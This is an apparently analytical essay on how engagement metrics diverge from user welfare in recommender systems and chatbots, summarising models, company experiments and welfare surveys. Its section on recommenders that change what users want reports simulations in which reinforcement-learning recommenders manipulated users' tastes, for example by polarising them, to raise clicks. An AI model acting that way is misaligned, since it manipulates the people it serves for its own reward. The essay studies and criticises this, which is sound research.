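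The formula for session length doesn't include v, the value of each item. If a company doubled the value of every video without changing how long people stayed interested, sessions would stay the same length. A team that judged changes by session length would see no reason to ship the improvement, unless the extra value brought in people who had stayed away.

Making content more moreish can also make it better for users, since a funnier clip may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting value rise with moreishness (v = v₀ + αp). If α is greater than W(1 − q), session length and utility rise together at first. Suppose again that W = 1 and q = 0.8, with v₀ = 2 and α = 1. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2 and utility rises from 5 to 6.5. Beyond that point, sessions keep lengthening but utility falls,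 reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when sessions last about 14.5 items (our arithmetic). A company that checked early on would have found that longer sessions meant happier users. If it never checked again, it could rely on that finding long after it had stopped being true.

In the paper's model, if the content with the longest sessions isn't the content that serves users best, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising session length gives users nearly the best experience available. Whether optimising engagement is harmful therefore depends on what content the platform has to choose from, and a platform can't tell that from session data alone.

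Other data might show whether content is moreish. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming more moreish. Break reminders can help too, because someone who is merely hooked will take the chance to leave, while someone who is still interested will carry on. The model also covers features such as autoplay, which makes the reflective self less likely to regain control. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, a platform has some reason to think that the gossip is more moreish. This inference depends on a designer's judgement about how autoplay affects people, which the viewing data can't supply.

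How much this matters in practice depends on how large p is. Kleinberg and colleagues base the two selves on decades of research into self-control problems, but they don't estimate p for any platform. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people get through a lot of content, and that recommenders therefore learn to predict reactive behaviour. That argument fits the model but doesn't measure how much of the behaviour people regret.

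Users may also have more control than the model allows. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users whose reflective side decides whether to engage and whose impulsive side decides for how long. It examines how far ahead they must plan to steer an algorithm towards their interests. For example, someone might skip a tempting video tonight so that the app suggests fewer like it next week. Users then have to correct the recommender themselves, and people who care little about next week will find this harder.

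### A better product that small steps don't reach

In the examples so far, a company had to choose between longer sessions and happier users. A company can also miss a design that would give it both. This can happen when its product is at a local optimum, meaning that no small change raises the metric, though a very different design would.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a platform builds a feed by randomly mixing several sources of content, users behave as if p, q and v were the weighted averages of the sources' values. In our own example, a video service has two sources, clips (p = 5/6, q = 0.8) and documentaries (p = 0, q = 0.92). Items from both are worth 2 to the user, W is 1, and the service currently shows only clips. We calculated the numbers below with the formulas above.

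| Share of documentaries | p | q | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.83 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.86 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.89 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A feed of nothing but documentaries would make sessions 25% longer and raise utility from 0 to 12.5. Users would be better off with each increase in the share of documentaries, but sessions would stay shorter than the original 10 items until that share reached about 82%. If the service tests a feed with 1% documentaries, sessions get about 2.5% shorter, and a team that ships only what lengthens sessions will drop the idea.

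Sessions shorten at first because compulsive viewing falls faster than interested viewing grows. When p is 5/6, people watch five extra items on impulse, and replacing a quarter of the clips cuts this to fewer than two. The number they watch out of real interest rises only from five to about six, because most of the feed is still clips that people tire of quickly. It rises much faster once almost everything in the feed holds their interest.

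The all-clips feed is a local optimum only because the service has these two sources to mix. If it found clips that were equally moreish but held people's interest for longer, adding them would raise both session length and utility straight away. Companies can vary many features of a real product, so they may often be able to escape a local optimum without a temporary loss, provided someone thinks of testing the right change.

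The service could also skip the intermediate steps and test an all-documentary feed. At least in the model, it would then find the better design in a single experiment. But most drastic redesigns are probably worse than the existing product, and a company can't know in advance which ones are better. Testing one change at a time is a sensible way to avoid disasters, but it keeps the product close to its starting design.

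Measuring total viewing over several months might have shown the benefit earlier. Users get nothing from a session of clips, so they have little reason to open the app. A session that is one-quarter documentaries is worth 4.2 to them, so they would probably come back more often once they noticed the difference. Total viewing could then rise even though each session was shorter, but a team would see this only if the test ran long enough for people to change their habits.

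### Short tests and slow reactions

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured slow changes in how people respond to its search ads. Showing more ads may bring Google more clicks today, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them, which Hohnhold and colleagues call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect. These changes take months, so an ordinary A/B test misses them.

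Running the test for longer doesn't work well, because the gradual effect is usually much smaller than the immediate effect of showing more ads, and the immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Google's researchers found it practically impossible to separate the two by statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment. After one group has seen more ads than another for several months, Google shows both groups the same pages. Any difference in how often the groups then click must come from what users learned earlier.

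This design has the drawback that no results are available until the end. To follow people's learning as it happens, Google added another group. Each day it picks a fresh random set of users who normally see the old version and shows them the new one for that day only. It compares them with the users who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same number of ads that day, so a difference in their clicking reflects their different histories. (Strictly speaking, Google randomised browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

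In ten experiments that varied the number and ranking of ads, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper by Hohnhold and colleagues, attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The researchers say this benefited both users and the business. They accept that short tests might suggest that more ads bring in more money, but consider this idea misguided over a longer period.

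Facebook had a similar experience with notifications, according to an account by its data scientists quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). In one experiment, some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users visited less at first, and a short test would have shown only the decline. But the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so it continued the experiment for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than among people who got the normal number of notifications. The data scientists report that satisfaction also rose.

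A company can sometimes avoid the temporary loss by choosing a better quantity to estimate. Instagram used to pick notifications by the chance that a user would click on them, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a switch to estimating how much difference each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalising repetitive notifications further reduced the total number sent and raised the click-through rate, the share that people click on. The higher rate is weak evidence that users benefited, since dropping the notifications people were least likely to click on will raise it almost automatically.

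All these reports come from the companies themselves, which are more likely to publicise an experiment in which users and profits both gained. The reports show that a short test can get the direction of an effect wrong, even on the company's own metric, but they are much weaker evidence that longer tests protect users in general. People who tire of notifications or bad ads use the product less, so over time the harm shows up in the metric. If a product is habit-forming, people may instead use it more, and a longer test will then make a harmful change look even better. The Kleinberg model leaves out this possibility, because in the model using the product today doesn't affect how much the user wants it tomorrow.

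Long tests are also too slow to use for every decision. Google's studies typically ran for about three months each, so Hohnhold and colleagues had only a few to learn from. They used these to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from early measurements, and Google used the model's predictions to judge shorter experiments. The model worked for many changes to ads but worked less well for changes to the user interface.

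According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a long-run holdout, a group of users who receive none of the changes, to measure the combined effect of many experiments. A holdout could reveal harm that builds up over hundreds of changes whose individual effects are too small to detect. But it doesn't show which changes caused the harm, and it reveals harm to users only if the company measures something closer to their welfare than engagement is.

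Competition may make a company unwilling to wait for the benefits it expects from a change. In the documentary example, a rival could fill the time users no longer spend on clips and earn advertising revenue from it, even though it couldn't easily win those users over with a better offer, because they are better off from the first step. The service would also have to explain to investors why sessions had become 25% shorter. This argument rests only on incentives and doesn't establish how often competition stops a company from making such a change.

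### Predicting one proxy with another

Companies also look for metrics that are faster to measure than the one they care about. A faster metric is useful when it predicts the slower one, but using it adds another step between what a company optimises and user welfare.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how this works for a chatbot at Meta. An A/B test of the chatbot takes seven days to produce a result on engagement, and Meta has more candidate versions than it can test. So the researchers built a way to predict the result before any user sees the new version. It has several steps:

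1. They label logged conversations by whether the user came back for a new session within six hours.
2. They train a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, to predict this from the conversation and the chatbot's answer.
3. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 prompts, taken from past conversations, and the classifier scores the answers.
4. A formula converts the difference in average score between the candidate and the current version, along with some other information about them, into a predicted change in seven-day engagement.

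They checked the predictions against 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests. The main check used 113 comparisons from eight tests that ran after they had fixed the formula. In 68 of these, the A/B test found a statistically clear change in engagement. The formula predicted 58 of the 68 correctly and never predicted a rise where there was a clear fall, or the reverse. (It also predicted 17 changes that the tests couldn't confirm.)

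The classifier's score did much worse without the formula, getting only 24 of the 68 right and predicting the wrong direction 31 times. All 31 errors came from comparisons between a more capable and a less capable model. In an earlier batch of tests, it predicted the wrong direction in all 22 such comparisons. The formula fixed this mainly by accounting for which model was more capable. Without the formula, a classifier trained on a plausible signal of engagement, users returning quickly, would have led Meta to favour the less engaging version in almost all of these comparisons.

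Li and colleagues found this problem because they could compare the predictions with real A/B tests. Meta mostly uses the tool to compare versions built on equally capable models. In those comparisons, the formula was right more often than not, but it wasn't clearly better than the raw score. The study covers a single product, and the researchers made the predictions before they knew the outcomes but chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

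Li and colleagues had no similar check on whether higher engagement was good for users. They write that "engagement is not user welfare" and that a user's return within six hours doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. They therefore recommend using the score only to decide which versions to test first, and leaving the final launch decision to people.

Deciding what to test still affects what a company ships. If the score ranks a version near the bottom, Meta may never run the A/B test that could have shown its advantages, let alone ask users about it. Li and colleagues acknowledge they can't say how often this would happen, since they only studied versions that Meta had tested. They also warn that a version that helps a small group of users, such as speakers of a less common language, could drop out because it barely changes the average.

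### When the metric barely registers what people value

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that this loss can be large even when everyone has perfect self-control. In its model, a platform shows a user two items at each visit, and the user picks the one they value more, or neither. Popular items have the same average value for everybody. Niche items have high value for a few enthusiasts and negative value for everyone else, with an average of zero across all users. The platform doesn't know who the enthusiasts are. Engagement is the number of times users pick an item, with later visits counting for less.

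If enthusiasts for niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing those items to anyone, so it never finds out who would have loved them.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It keeps doing so for users who choose the niche item and shows the others only popular items from then on. When popular items are worth 1, a user who isn't an enthusiast will turn down the first niche item about nine times in ten (our arithmetic), so for most people the experiment is over after one visit. The results depend on how patient the platform is, which the model represents with a discount factor δ, the weight of each visit relative to the one before:

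| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Engagement and utility differ so much because the metric counts each choice once, however much the user values it. Suppose one user in a thousand is an enthusiast for a niche item. In the model, that item is worth 999 to the enthusiast, or about 1 per user on average. This is a large gain, since a visit to the popular-only feed is worth about 1.9. But the enthusiast would probably have picked a popular item anyway, so showing them the niche item adds less than a fifth of a click to each of their visits, and that increase is averaged over a thousand users.

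The 53% figure depends on the extreme assumption that enthusiasts value niche items more and more as they become rarer. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a less artificial distribution of tastes, in which the platform had no advance knowledge of what users value. When very strong preferences were less common, showing only popular items still produced slightly more engagement but significantly less utility. In the model, people always choose whatever is best for them. If the niche items were also hard to stop consuming, some of the apparent gain in utility could be compulsion.

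A longer test helps less here than it did with notifications. Facebook's usage eventually rose above its starting point, so waiting was enough to show that the change was worthwhile. In the table, the loss of engagement shrinks as the time horizon grows but never becomes a gain. A platform that ships only what raises engagement would therefore reject the mixed feed at every time horizon. If it accepted a loss of about one choice in a thousand, it could provide most of the benefit without measuring utility.

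## Who games the metric, and how?

In the Besbes model, the platform chooses among existing items for users whose tastes don't change. On a real platform, video makers adapt to the ranking, and what people watch can change what they like. Both allow proxy gaming, which means raising a metric in ways that don't serve its purpose. Producers, staff and users can all do this, and so can the recommender, without anyone intending it.

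### Producers who make content for the ranking

Producers decide what content is available to recommend. They earn views and money when the ranking favours their work, and the easiest way to rise in the ranking may make the work worse for users. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart, and *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses its consequences.

In their model, each producer makes one video and decides how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. A trick might be a misleading thumbnail, or the moreishness of the Kleinberg model. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but only quality makes users better off. The simplest version uses three formulas:

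engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = α + quality − tricks/t

producer's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here α is the utility a user gets from a video made with no effort, t is the user's tolerance of tricks, and γ, which is always below 1, is the effort tricks take relative to quality. Users turn down any video with negative utility. Of the remaining videos, the platform shows each user the one that scores highest, and a producer earns 1 for reaching the whole audience. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no producer could do better by changing strategy.

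Take two producers, free tricks (γ = 0), and users who all have t = 1 and α = 1. We calculated these averages for the video that users see from the paper's equilibrium formulas:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under engagement ranking, each producer adds as many tricks as users will tolerate. To add more without losing users, the producer has to improve the video. Competition therefore raises quality, but producers use every improvement to add more tricks, so users end up no better off than if they had watched nothing. Under quality ranking, producers make equally good videos without the tricks. Under random recommendations, producers make no effort, but users still do better than under engagement ranking if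 α, the value they get from a video made with no effort, is positive. If α is zero, users get no net benefit under either system.

Making tricks harder to produce doesn't necessarily improve quality. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, the average quality that users see under engagement ranking falls from 0.67 to 0.14 (our arithmetic), because producers must now put effort into the tricks they need to compete. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could therefore improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, which would save producers the effort of working out how to game it. But users' utility depends on more than quality, and in this example it is slightly higher when tricks are harder to produce (0.08 against 0), so publishing the formula would leave users marginally worse off despite raising quality.

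In the table, engagement ranking at least gives the platform more engagement. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it never gives less engagement than quality ranking when all users have the same tolerance for tricks, but it can when tolerance varies widely. A video with as many tricks as the most tolerant users accept drives everyone else away, while a milder video loses the tolerant users to a rival with more tricks. Each producer therefore aims at one narrow group, which is worth too little to justify spending much on quality. If the platform ranks by quality instead, no producer uses tricks and every user accepts the same videos, so producers invest more in quality to win the whole audience.

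The paper's example has two producers, tricks that are free to use, and many types of user, whose tolerances range from almost 0 to about 1.7. As the number of types grows, quality under engagement ranking falls towards zero. We calculate that average engagement approaches 0.34, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, partly because the least tolerant users often find nothing they will watch. The effect on welfare is less clear when users differ. In examples with two types of user, engagement ranking can serve people better than random choice if the types are fairly similar, and worse if they are far apart.

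The model predicts that better content will also contain more tricks, since users tolerate tricks only in good content. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. They used the anger of a tweet's author as a sign of tricks and the number of likes as a sign of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only show that anger attracts likes.

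The model assumes that a platform can observe quality and that users can judge a video before they watch it. Real platforms can't observe quality directly, so they could rank by it only roughly, for instance by asking some users for feedback. Clickbait is designed to stop users from judging a video in advance, so real users could end up below zero.

### Recommenders that change what users want

If a company trains a recommender to maximise engagement over many steps, the recommender's score can rise when users become easier to please or predict. Users may then lose interests, or acquire ones they would not have wanted.

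Suppose someone clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 10% of posts about political scandals, but would click on 60% of scandal posts after seeing ten of them (the numbers are invented). A ranker that predicts only the next click will keep showing gardening posts and get about 30 clicks from 100 posts. Showing only scandal posts would get about 55. Training the ranker to maximise total clicks over all 100 posts therefore favours changing the person's taste, even though nobody asked for that.

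Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) summarise his claim that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning may come to select items partly for their long-term influence on users, and so alter their interests and beliefs. They call this user tampering. Their test for it compares the policy a system has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect what users want. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation, but hardly on a real platform.

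Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The trained system first inferred which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, for roughly the second quarter of the session. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which by then they were more likely to click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists' tastes didn't respond to the posts, and the system showed them what they already liked.

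Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The simulation therefore shows that a standard learning method will find and use such an effect if one exists, but not how large the effect is in real people. A much cruder rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding user tampering, but it would have to do so deliberately, since training led to tampering each time the researchers repeated it.

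In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) simulated a different route to the same result. Their simulated users choose less randomly when they hold certain tastes, which makes them easier to serve. The users' tastes also drift to suit what they expect to see. The table gives the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

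| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises responses over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The same, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimises over many steps gets 31% more engagement than the one that optimises only for the next response, but its recommendations are worth nothing when judged by users' original tastes. An engagement metric doesn't capture this because it measures only what users want now. The next-response recommender also moves users in the same direction, though less strongly. In the simulation, the penalty fixes most of the problem but reduces engagement by 30%.

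Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to check a recommender before release. A company would train a model on its logs to predict how users' tastes would develop under the new system, and compare this with the prediction for random recommendations. In the simulation, these estimates were sometimes far off but still ranked the recommenders correctly.

It is hard to say which changes in taste are bad. A music app that leads someone to love jazz has also changed their preferences, and a penalty for any departure from their old tastes would treat this as harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models the general problem formally. In its model, a person's reward function can change in response to what an AI system does, so the same event may get different scores before and after the change. The paper compares eight definitions of what such a system should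 maximise and finds that all of them may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. The problem applies to chatbots trained on users' ratings as well as to feeds.

One reply to these arguments is that many deployed rankers predict a person's response to a single item rather than planning a sequence of items. Carroll and colleagues accept that recommenders have traditionally worked this way. They chose simulation conditions in which the incentive to shift people's tastes would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and say that not all real settings will be like this.

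The reply is weaker now that YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning. A/B tests also select for whatever raises engagement, so a company will probably keep a version that raises it by changing people's tastes, even if its ranker doesn't plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work by David Krueger and colleagues on how such shifts can emerge when an outer process selects among many models. A/B tests are a slower and noisier form of selection, so they would probably produce these effects less reliably than direct training.

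There is very little evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. Google's experiments on ads blindness found that what people see changes how they respond months later, but they don't show that any system learned to exploit the change. To show this, researchers would need access to a company's training runs and an independent record of what its users liked before and after.

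### Staff who mistake the measure for the goal

Staff decide which metric to raise, which changes to test and which to release. A clear number helps them settle arguments and may earn them a bonus. These incentives make them less likely to notice when the metric diverges from users' welfare, although they are the people best placed to do so.

Management accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for managers' tendency to lose sight of a goal and act as though its measure were the goal. For example, a manager responsible for improving customer satisfaction may come to believe that the satisfaction survey score is the same thing as customer satisfaction.

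Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term "surrogation", demonstrated the effect in a 2012 study. Managers tended to choose whatever maximised the measure, even when this worked against the strategy it stood for. Paying them according to the measure made this tendency stronger. But the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the payment, and even when maximising the measure meant giving up money, so the managers can't have been acting only for the bonus. Basing their pay on several measures reduced the extra surrogation that pay had caused.

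Later experiments suggest how this happens. Paul Black and colleagues found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause it, even if they know the measure counts no more towards their pay than others do. Jeremiah Bentley found that people paid on a measure first distort their decisions to suit it and then change their beliefs about how well it tracks the outcome, possibly to avoid feeling inconsistent. Both effects shrank when he let people explain their decisions in writing. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy, though just taking part in the discussion didn't seem to help.

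Surrogation could lead a company that measures welfare badly to stop wanting a better measure. After years of raising watch time, a team that set out to satisfy viewers may come to see watch time as the same thing as satisfaction, and so see no reason to pay for surveys. Tayler and Michael Harris think something similar happened at the American bank Wells Fargo, where a target for selling customers additional products replaced the strategy of building long-term relationships. The result was a large scandal over fraudulent accounts.

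Executives sometimes encourage surrogation on purpose. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior executives designed dashboards to focus the managers below them on chosen measures, and that those managers believed this focus improved performance. This may work well when the measure is good. All this research comes from general management, so we can only guess how strong surrogation is among people who run feeds or chatbots.

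### Users who rate strategically

Users control the clicks, likes and ratings that a recommender learns from. Someone who knows this may like a post to see more of the same, or to get it shown to other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others see. Some users do this in organised groups. On TikTok, for instance, users have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors that they believe the algorithm suppresses.

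Fedorova and colleagues model a platform where most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The platform can't learn every user's opinion of every item, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. A pattern's strength, called its singular value, grows with the number of people who share the taste and with how highly they rate the items. If the minority's pattern falls below the cutoff, the platform estimates that nobody likes the niche items and shows popular items to the minority instead.

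In our own small example, 100 people rate a popular item 1, four fans rate a niche item 1, and all other ratings are zero. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 2. If the platform discards patterns weaker than 3, the fans never see the item they like. If 50 of the majority, who have no interest in the niche item, rate it 0.9, the strength of the second pattern rises to 4.4, so the platform keeps it and recommends the niche item to the fans. The 50 still see the popular item because they rate it higher. But if all 100 rate the niche item 0.9, the second strength drops to 1.5. The niche item then looks like another item the majority enjoys, and the fans go back to seeing the popular one.

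Fedorova and colleagues prove that when the group's size and the rating it gives meet certain conditions, the fans gain and nobody gets a worse recommendation. The platform also gains, whether it cares about accurate recommendations or total engagement, since the group's extra ratings count as engagement. So a protest against the algorithm can make money for the company that runs it. The model leaves out the time people spend on content they don't enjoy, which is a real burden on the group.

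To test the idea on realistic data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model on the histories of about 85,000 users of the book site Goodreads to recommend young-adult novels. Without collective action, the model recommended Edwidge Danticat's book over books by popular authors to 7% of the test users who had shelved it. The researchers then altered the training data as if 80% of the readers of the most popular books had each added one of ten niche books to their shelves. The figure for Danticat rose to 93%, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Only 15 test users had shelved her book, though, and real campaigns are unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, but they didn't test this.

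Groups with worse intentions, such as people who run bots or organise waves of negative reviews, can use the same methods, and other users may then get worse recommendations. Even a benevolent campaign makes engagement less reliable as evidence of what people want. In the small example, a platform that took the 50 ratings of 0.9 as signs of enjoyment would be wrong about all 50 people, even though its recommendations had improved.

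## How can user welfare be measured?

Clicks and ratings can mislead a platform about what people enjoy, so a company that wants to know whether its users are better off needs other evidence. The right evidence depends on which account of well-being the company adopts. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

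### One user, three verdicts

Sam, an invented user, spends four hours a day on a social media app. He spends about half of that time moderating a group for people who share his chronic illness, and the rest watching short videos, often until one in the morning. Moderating makes him tense, and his mood is slightly better on days when the app is down. He still wouldn't give up the group, because helping its members matters more to him than feeling relaxed. He met his closest friends through the group, but he sleeps less than six hours a night.

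Theories of welfare disagree about whether Sam would be better off without the app. A hedonist would say he would be slightly better off, while a desire theorist would probably say he would not. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh his friendships against his sleep and could reach either conclusion.

It is also unclear what Sam wants. His revealed preference, meaning what he chooses, is to spend all four hours on the app. His stated preference, meaning what he says he wants when asked, is to use it less. If he thought it over carefully, he would keep the group and stop watching the late-night videos. That considered answer would be the most useful to a designer, but it is also the hardest to collect.

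All three accounts have well-known difficulties. If only feelings count, viewers who are happy with false videos about a flat Earth are doing well. If welfare is getting what one wants, a product can make people better off by changing their wants to match what it offers, as some of the simulated recommenders did. If welfare is a list of objective goods, somebody has to write the list, and few people would want a video service to decide how many friends they should have. A company can often avoid choosing between the accounts, because many changes make people happier, healthier and more satisfied at once. For users like Sam the accounts conflict, and a company that measures only one of these things has chosen one account over the others, perhaps without noticing.

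### Asking people

The cheapest method is a survey inside the product. A service picks some users at random and asks, for instance, whether the post they just read was worth their time. This misses people who have quit and overrepresents those who visit often. Suppose a service has 100 satisfied users who visit daily and 100 dissatisfied users who visit once a week. If it surveys a random sample of visits and everyone replies honestly, about 88% of the answers will be positive, although only half of its users are satisfied. The service can correct for this by weighting the answers or sampling people instead of visits, but it still has to find the people who quit.

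When asked what they want, people also tend to describe the person they would like to be. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia", and returned it unwatched four months later. The order wasn't a mistake, since the subscriber did eventually watch the film, on a 15-hour flight. But a recommender that relied on stated preferences would have kept offering a film that went unwatched on ordinary evenings. The paper also cites a study of the rental service Quickflix that found a similar gap between the films people put in their queue and the order in which they watched them.

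Experience sampling avoids some of these problems. Researchers send prompts to people's phones at random moments and ask how they feel and what they are doing, so nobody has to remember last week's mood. The prompts interrupt people, who may ignore them when busy or absorbed. The method also mainly measures welfare as the hedonist defines it, so it would pick up Sam's tension but not how much he values his group.

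A more serious problem is that a log of moods doesn't show what caused them. If people feel worse while scrolling, the app may have lowered their mood, or they may have opened it because they were bored or lonely. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compares survey data with a randomised experiment on the same people. The usual statistical methods for surveys gave results that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This casts doubt on much of the research on social media and mood, which relies mainly on correlations. One review cited in the paper covers 226 such studies.

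### The price of leaving

Economists often value a free product by finding out how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In a common procedure, each participant names the lowest payment they would accept to quit for a set period, such as four weeks. A computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the participant is paid the offered amount and has to quit. If it is lower, nothing happens. Participants do best by answering honestly, because naming too high a price could make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and naming too low a price could make them quit for too little.

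Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, combined prices of this kind with an experiment. They randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid some to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median participant wanted about $100 to do this, suggesting that they valued Facebook highly. Yet the people who left reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). They spent more time socialising with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the payments ended, they used Facebook much less than before and wanted less money to give it up again.

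Allcott and colleagues take the fall in price as a sign that the usual economic measures may overstate how much people benefit from Facebook. But the price may also have fallen because people lost touch, during their month away, with the contacts who made Facebook worth using. The rise in well-being counts against this explanation, but only if well-being is what people valued Facebook for. Someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with politics, just as Sam accepts tension to help his group.

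The price may also be high because people find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used a randomised experiment to separate two reasons for this, habit formation and self-control problems. They paid some people to use social media less for a limited time. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. They let people set limits on their own future screen time, and the limits reduced use substantially. This suggests self-control problems, because people who always used their phones as much as they intended would have no reason to set limits. The experiment also suggested that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

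An economic model fitted to these results attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who uses it for two hours. The figure depends on the model, and it estimates how much less people would use social media without these problems, not how much harm the extra use does. It still suggests that the impulsive self in the Kleinberg model accounts for a substantial part of real behaviour. It also means that the price people ask to give up social media is an imperfect measure of its benefit, because someone may ask for $100 partly to make up for a month of cravings.

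### When everyone would rather everyone left

The price people put on a product can mislead even if they have perfect self-control, because it depends on what others do. A student may get little out of TikTok and still hate to be the only one in her year who isn't on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) used real payments to elicit the preferences of more than 1,000 college students. On average, students who used TikTok wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while other students stayed, but they would have paid $28 for the others to leave along with them. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

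These answers are consistent. If the present situation, in which everyone uses TikTok, has a value of zero, the average user values leaving while others stay at −$59 and everyone leaving at +$28. The usual method compares staying with leaving alone, so it values TikTok at $59 per user. It doesn't account for how TikTok's popularity makes leaving alone so unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because people keep using a product they would prefer didn't exist.

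The study's participants were students, who probably care more than most people about what their peers are doing, and they had to value a situation that few of them had experienced. Some may have underestimated how much they would miss a platform. But if the result is roughly right, no experiment that changes one person's use at a time can measure the full effect of a social network on its users.

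### What paid deactivation leaves out

The largest deactivation study so far took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds, and Allcott and colleagues selected 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They offered a random 27% of the users on each platform $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 for staying off for the first week only, so that everyone knew they were in a deactivation study and any difference between the two groups came from the remaining five weeks.

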